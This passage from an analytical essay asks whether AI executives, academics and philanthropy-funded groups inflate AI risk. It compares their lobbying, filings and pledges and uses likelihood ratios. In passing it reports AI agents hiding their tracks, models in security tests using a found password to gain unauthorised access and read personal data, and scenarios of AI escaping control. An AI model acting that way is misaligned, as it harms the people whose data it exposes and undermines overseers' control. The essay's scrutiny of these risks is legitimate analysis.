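Two of the best-known sceptics now recommend making AI companies liable for what their agents do. They also want more investment in AI control, meaning security measures that hold even when an agent misbehaves, and think this would achieve more than extra work on making agents behave well. They are not sure that AI will make cyberattacks easier to carry out than to stop, but they consider the evidence strong enough for urgent action. They therefore support acting on at least one AI risk before the uncertainty is resolved.

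They have kept what they call the continuity hypothesis. They think the incidents support it, because people noticed the rogue agents while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks. But many people who fear a catastrophe also expect small incidents before large ones, so small incidents don't favour either view by much. The list of known incidents would also leave out agents that hid their tracks well. Discovering that agents had been doing serious harm for months before anyone noticed would be evidence against the hypothesis.

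Kapoor and Narayanan responded to the evidence, changed their policy advice and hold a view that future events could count against. From the same 20 percent starting point, the likelihood ratio of 0.4 lowers the chance that their doubt is manufactured to 9 percent, and a lower starting point would be more appropriate for two academics. They may still be too confident that the first serious failures will be small and easy to see, but that is a disagreement about AI that doesn't depend on whether they are sincere.

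## Testing arguments that AI risk is grave

People who warn about AI can also profit from what they say. In April 2026 AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, published *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), which argues that AI executives have reversed the tobacco industry's method. Cigarette companies asked for more evidence of a present harm, whereas AI executives talk about future catastrophes. According to the article, this makes today's problems, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look small, and implies that the products are immensely powerful and that only their makers can control them.

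By analogy with manufactured doubt, manufactured alarm would be alarm that someone produces or amplifies beyond what the evidence warrants, to protect an interest.

### The evidence for the charge

Kayser-Bril points out that the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 listed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the statement's words and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

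The sequence fits the charge, but OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, which gave officials their own reason to lengthen the list. Kayser-Bril has no evidence like the tobacco memos and thinks a secret agreement is unlikely. It is more likely that the executives noticed the story worked and kept telling it.

In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, and Kayser-Bril notes that none of these executives then stopped their own development. That looks insincere, but someone can want everyone to stop and still see no point in stopping alone. If the call was meant to keep regulation away, it had limited success in the EU, which by February 2025 had adopted most of the evidence-gathering measures that Casper and colleagues wanted.

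The claim about distraction is harder to check. Research on fat could mislead people about sugar because the two were rival explanations of the same disease. Future catastrophes and present discrimination compete only for attention, since evidence for one isn't evidence against the other, and a legislature can attend to both. Kayser-Bril may be right that they competed in Brussels in 2023, but nobody knows what the politicians would have done if they had heard less about extinction.

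The charge treats "the AI industry" as the speaker, but many of the people giving these warnings don't work in it.

| Group | What alarm could bring them | What it could cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | A reputation for powerful products and responsible management | Strict rules, lawsuits and political attacks |
| Academics without company ties | Attention, grants and seats on panels | Standing among sceptical colleagues, and access to company models |
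| Organisations funded by worried philanthropists | Donations and influence | Credibility, if their forecasts fail |

### Company warnings and company lobbying

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement. Their companies' positions on particular laws show what they were willing to accept in response to the danger. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, compiled these positions up to July 2025, before the two Illinois bills.

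| Proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2022–23 | No public record found | Lobbied to weaken duties on general-purpose models |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Asked for changes, then said its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" | Opposed |
| Federal override of state AI laws, 2025 | Opposed | Supported |
| Illinois SB 3444 (limits on liability), 2026 | Opposed | Supported |
| Illinois SB 315 (safety audits), 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |

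OpenAI argued that SB 1047 would hinder innovation and might drive advanced research abroad, and that a single national framework would be better than differing state laws. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to let companies satisfy state law by following federal or international frameworks (Lehane 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047 and supported overriding state laws, for similar reasons. Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, supported SB 1047.

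SB 3444 looks like the clearest mismatch. Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that under the bill, a developer with a published safety plan would not be liable if its model killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, unless the developer had acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI said the approach reduces the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on stricter liability bills, told Munis it was "pretty indefensible".

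Yet OpenAI's support for the bill is poor evidence that it disbelieves its own warnings, because protection from lawsuits over mass deaths is worth most to a company that thinks mass deaths are possible. The support suggests that OpenAI wanted other people to bear some of the losses from a danger it took seriously. This is a reason to distrust its policy advice more than its description of the risk.

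A few months later OpenAI and Anthropic were on the same side, both endorsing Illinois's SB 315. The law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to pay for yearly independent audits. Trade groups objected that there were no certified auditors or agreed standards yet. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the audits are fairly modest, because auditors will check only whether a company follows its own plan, and the audit requirement starts in 2028. By endorsing the bill, the two companies accepted some new burdens, but not large ones.

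Counting lobbyists helps less than comparing positions. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) cites the extinction statement alongside the number of US federal lobbyists who reported working on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles. That number rose from 1,332 in 2022 to 3,570 in 2025, when it was more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists. But the count includes anyone who reported these subjects, whatever they were asking for, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the 31 clients with the most such lobbyists.

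### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had the more consistent record until October 2026, when Politico obtained a bill the company had been quietly showing members of Congress. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the bill's main condition is that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

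The figure of 50 deaths is not self-explanatory, though Lansing (2026) treated it that way in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*. The wording follows California's existing laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The procedure for blocking a model is more revealing. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no deference to the department or to outside evaluators. The bill tells the court to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of failing to block one. Evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay them.

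The bill would also override several state laws, including SB 315, which Anthropic had endorsed that same year. In 2025 Anthropic had opposed a proposal to override state laws. These positions can be reconciled, because the 2025 proposal would have removed state rules without comparable federal replacements. But Anthropic's replacement for state rules might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

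An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft reflected proposals the company had openly advocated since June and called them "sensible policies". After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft's language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Hashim, who is otherwise scathing, says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

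All of this is consistent with what Anthropic says about the danger, but it suggests that the company is at least as worried about what the government might do to it. That worry has some basis, since President Trump said in February 2026 that he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

### What Anthropic told investors

Ten days after the leak, Anthropic published the filing that US companies must make before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent.

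The passage in the filing is more guarded than the headlines. Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI, without appropriate safeguards, could pose such risks. The passage reports other people's concerns and attaches a condition, so it differs in emphasis from Amodei's estimate but doesn't contradict it.

Journalists also emphasized the length of the risk section. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages describe risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted about 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's. But Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, used 50,400, and nobody accuses it of using fears of catastrophe to promote itself.

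The cross-audience comparison therefore shows no contradiction, but this is only a small point in Anthropic's favour because the filing is not independent of the public warnings. Anthropic's chief executive talks about a 10 to 25 percent chance of disaster, so the company could hardly leave the subject out of a filing that shareholders can sue over.

Specific admissions are better evidence of sincerity than general ones. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found, changed settings and read an individual's personal information. The company said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their tasks. A vague warning about powerful AI might help a company win customers, but disclosing these incidents could also expose Anthropic to lawsuits.

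Anthropic's warnings about AI risk bring it both customers and trouble. Ortutay observes that it courts businesses by stressing safety. But Anthropic told investors that the rules it advocates could slow its growth relative to competitors, and that regulators had already used its disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, adds that the company fears selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts. However, its most expensive fight with Washington began with its refusal to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, rather than with its warnings about AI risk.

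### Pledges to pause

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to stop developing a model if it came too close to specified dangers. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. The seven outside reviewers called this moving the goalposts. They urged Anthropic to reverse the changes in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had contained its pledge.

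Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action and that several of the reviewers share its worries. Those views could have influenced the grades, which are judgements. Anthropic came first with a C+. The three companies that failed, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, were among the four that didn't answer the institute's survey, so missing information may have lowered their marks. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that release their models for others to adapt. The finding about pledges depends much less on who the reviewers were, because anyone can compare the old documents with the new ones.

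Dropping the pledge is only weak evidence that the companies never believed their warnings, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1, because it is likely whether or not they were sincere. A company that made the pledge for publicity would drop it once it became expensive. But so might a company that sincerely feared disaster and expected its rivals to carry on, since pausing alone would give them the lead without making anyone much safer.

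The company's next actions are better evidence. A company that would pause only if its rivals did should want a law that could make them all pause. OpenAI has called for global institutions to slow development when needed, and Anthropic told investors it wants industry-wide standards so that AI does not advance faster than safety work. Anthropic's draft bill falls well short of that, and the reviewers told OpenAI to align its policy positions with its safety commitments.

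The retreat also weakens an argument against regulation. Companies could withdraw the voluntary promises that politicians relied on in 2023, and four companies have now partly done so.

When the reviewers compared words with conduct, they objected that leaders' public messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were too reassuring. They also said that Mistral's leaders downplay the most serious risks and sometimes dismiss them. This part of the comparison counts against the AlgorithmWatch charge, because it would be hard to reconcile with an industry-wide strategy of alarm.

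### Letting outsiders in

One of the five questions about a proposed test concerned control over what the public learns about a company's models. A company can give up some of that control. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of the testing organisation METR access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

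A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

This is far more than the cigarette companies ever conceded, since their lawyers helped decide what the industry's scientists studied. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners have legal authority and the bank can't ask them to leave. An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to be lenient, even if they are free to publish everything. Philip Morris, for example, got the changes it wanted to the review of sudden infant death even though the author had the final say.

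Delay also matters more for AI than for most products, because a report that comes out months after a model's release can't help anyone decide whether to use it. Readers can check whether the evaluators state what they were not allowed to examine, mark their redactions and publish before the model's release. The best evidence that the arrangement works would be a published report that embarrassed the company.

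### Academics without company ties

The charge fits this group badly. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, one of the seven reviewers, called the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous". In October 2026, Transformer quoted Yoshua Bengio as telling people who prioritise safety to leave the leading AI companies. Neither statement is likely to help those companies sell their products.

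Some of these academics do address present harms. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, has said it is conceivable that humanity is only a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence. Tanglis and O'Grady also quote his January 2026 warning that rich people would use AI to replace workers and that most people would end up poorer.

A reviewer with no company tie may still not be neutral. Krueger founded an organisation called Evitable and co-wrote the paper on evidence-based policy with Casper. Stuart Russell, another reviewer, directs a research centre at Berkeley that has received grants from Open Philanthropy, which also funded the forecasting project on AI risk. The index's biographies list both men's posts but no grants. The index could easily add the grants, and one would ask the same of the seventeen researchers who wrote about evidence-based policy.

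Their forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In 2016 Hinton, then at Google, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals are still training radiologists. Experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament underestimated how fast AI would improve. These were mostly forecasts of what AI can do, and a good record on those would not show that someone can predict a catastrophe.

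### Organisations that philanthropists fund

Open Philanthropy funds a large share of the work on AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who was also an early investor in Anthropic, so it is not completely separate from the AI companies. Praise for Anthropic from an organisation that Open Philanthropy funds therefore deserves closer scrutiny than criticism does.

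Selective funding is a bigger concern than bribery. A donor who fears AI will naturally support researchers who already fear it, and those researchers will then publish more than others, as happened with the heart drugs. Twenty groups with the same funder and reading list may agree because of what they share, so by Goldman's arithmetic the twentieth group's agreement adds little evidence to the first's.

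One check is whether these organisations publish results that don't suit their funders, and some do. Rosenberg and colleagues disclosed Open Philanthropy's funding and reported that the worried forecasters had not persuaded the sceptics. The Future of Life Institute took $10 million from Musk in 2015, and its reviewers have now given his company a failing grade.

*AI 2027*, a well-known forecast from this group, was published by a nonprofit in April 2025 and describes AI automating AI research and escaping human control within a few years. That November its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario and that his own estimate was now around 2030. A campaigner who only wanted to cause alarm would have had little reason to say this.

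The worried forecasters of 2023 were unusually clear about what would reassure them. If experts agreed on a theoretical way to make AI safe, the forecasters' median estimate of the risk would fall from their final 20 percent to 2 percent, or from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 1 to 49. That shift implies that they considered such agreement about 12 times as likely in a world that avoids catastrophe as in one that doesn't. They gave it only a 5 percent chance of happening by 2030, but someone with a fixed conclusion wouldn't have named it as a reason to worry less.

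Reassuring results from tests for dangerous abilities would move them much less, by 3.5 percentage points in the typical pair. This makes the worried side's view hard to change with experiments, which a sceptic may find exasperating, but the answer makes sense for someone who fears later systems.

Company leaders have been vaguer. According to Ortutay, Amodei warned in September 2026 that within a year, and perhaps within six months, AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents to seize control of the internet. Amodei deserves credit for giving a date, but a claim about what AI might be able to do is hard to refute. If no such takeover has happened by September 2027, Amodei can still say that the capability existed and nobody used it.

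### When an interested party is right

Barry Marshall was right that bacteria cause ulcers, even though his sponsors sold a medicine that killed those bacteria. A motive to give a warning affects how much the warning adds to other evidence, but it can't make the danger less likely.

Suppose a listener starts at 5 percent, the median estimate among AI researchers in the 2023 survey. A warning from an independent expert as reliable as Goldman's expert X has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it raises the listener's estimate to 17 percent. Now suppose the warning comes from an executive who is equally likely to be that sort of expert or someone who would warn in any case.

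The listener would then hear the warning 90 percent of the time if the danger is grave and 60 percent of the time if it isn't. The ratio is 1.5, so the listener's estimate should rise from 5 to about 7 percent. If the executive would certainly warn either way, the estimate should stay at 5 percent. The warning doesn't lower the estimate in any version of this calculation, so someone who says "they only want to sell it, so it must be safe" is mistaken.

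An AI company's warning about AI is weaker evidence of danger than it would be if the warning could only hurt the company. A cigarette company would have been hurt by voicing fears about its product, but some of Anthropic's customers choose it partly because it worries about AI risk. It is therefore a mistake to argue, as people sometimes do, that the danger must be real if even the builders are afraid.

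### A verdict on each group

The first step is still to judge the claim. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent is on the high side of experts' estimates but within their range. No one can yet say that such warnings go beyond the evidence, so none of the three groups' warnings meets the definition of manufactured alarm. Some speakers may still be making the danger sound worse than they have grounds to believe because doing so helps them. The illustrative ratios give a rough idea of how likely that is.

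Fifty percent is a fair starting probability that OpenAI and Anthropic are inflating the danger, the same as for investors lobbying about their own investments. Both companies have disclosed awkward evidence and let in outside testers, which together are 0.4 times as likely from a company that inflates the danger as from one that doesn't. Lobbying that would weaken the response to the danger might be twice as likely from a company that inflates it. The weakened pledges probably have the same commercial cause as the lobbying, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence. For the other two groups, 20 percent is a generous starting point.

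| Group | Chance that an interest is inflating the alarm | How well the charge fits |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic | 44%, or 58% if outside testing doesn't count as a test | Partly |
| Academics without company ties | 9% | Poorly |
| Organisations funded by worried philanthropists | 9%, or 15% for one that names no test | Poorly for selling products, better for repeating one another |

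The figures for the companies are too low to justify an accusation but high enough to justify asking specialists who have no ties to them. A reader who wants to know how dangerous AI is should largely set aside the executives' general warnings and look at their specific disclosures. The companies' proposals for regulation need the closest reading, because their interests are clearest and their records least consistent on that subject. Readers should check Google DeepMind and Meta for excessive reassurance at least as much as for alarm.

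Readers should consider the academics' arguments on their merits, with the academics' grants listed. Both the academics and the philanthropically funded organisations may be wrong. The organisations' independence from one another is more in doubt than their honesty, so a reader who finds ten of their reports in agreement should count only those that used different evidence.
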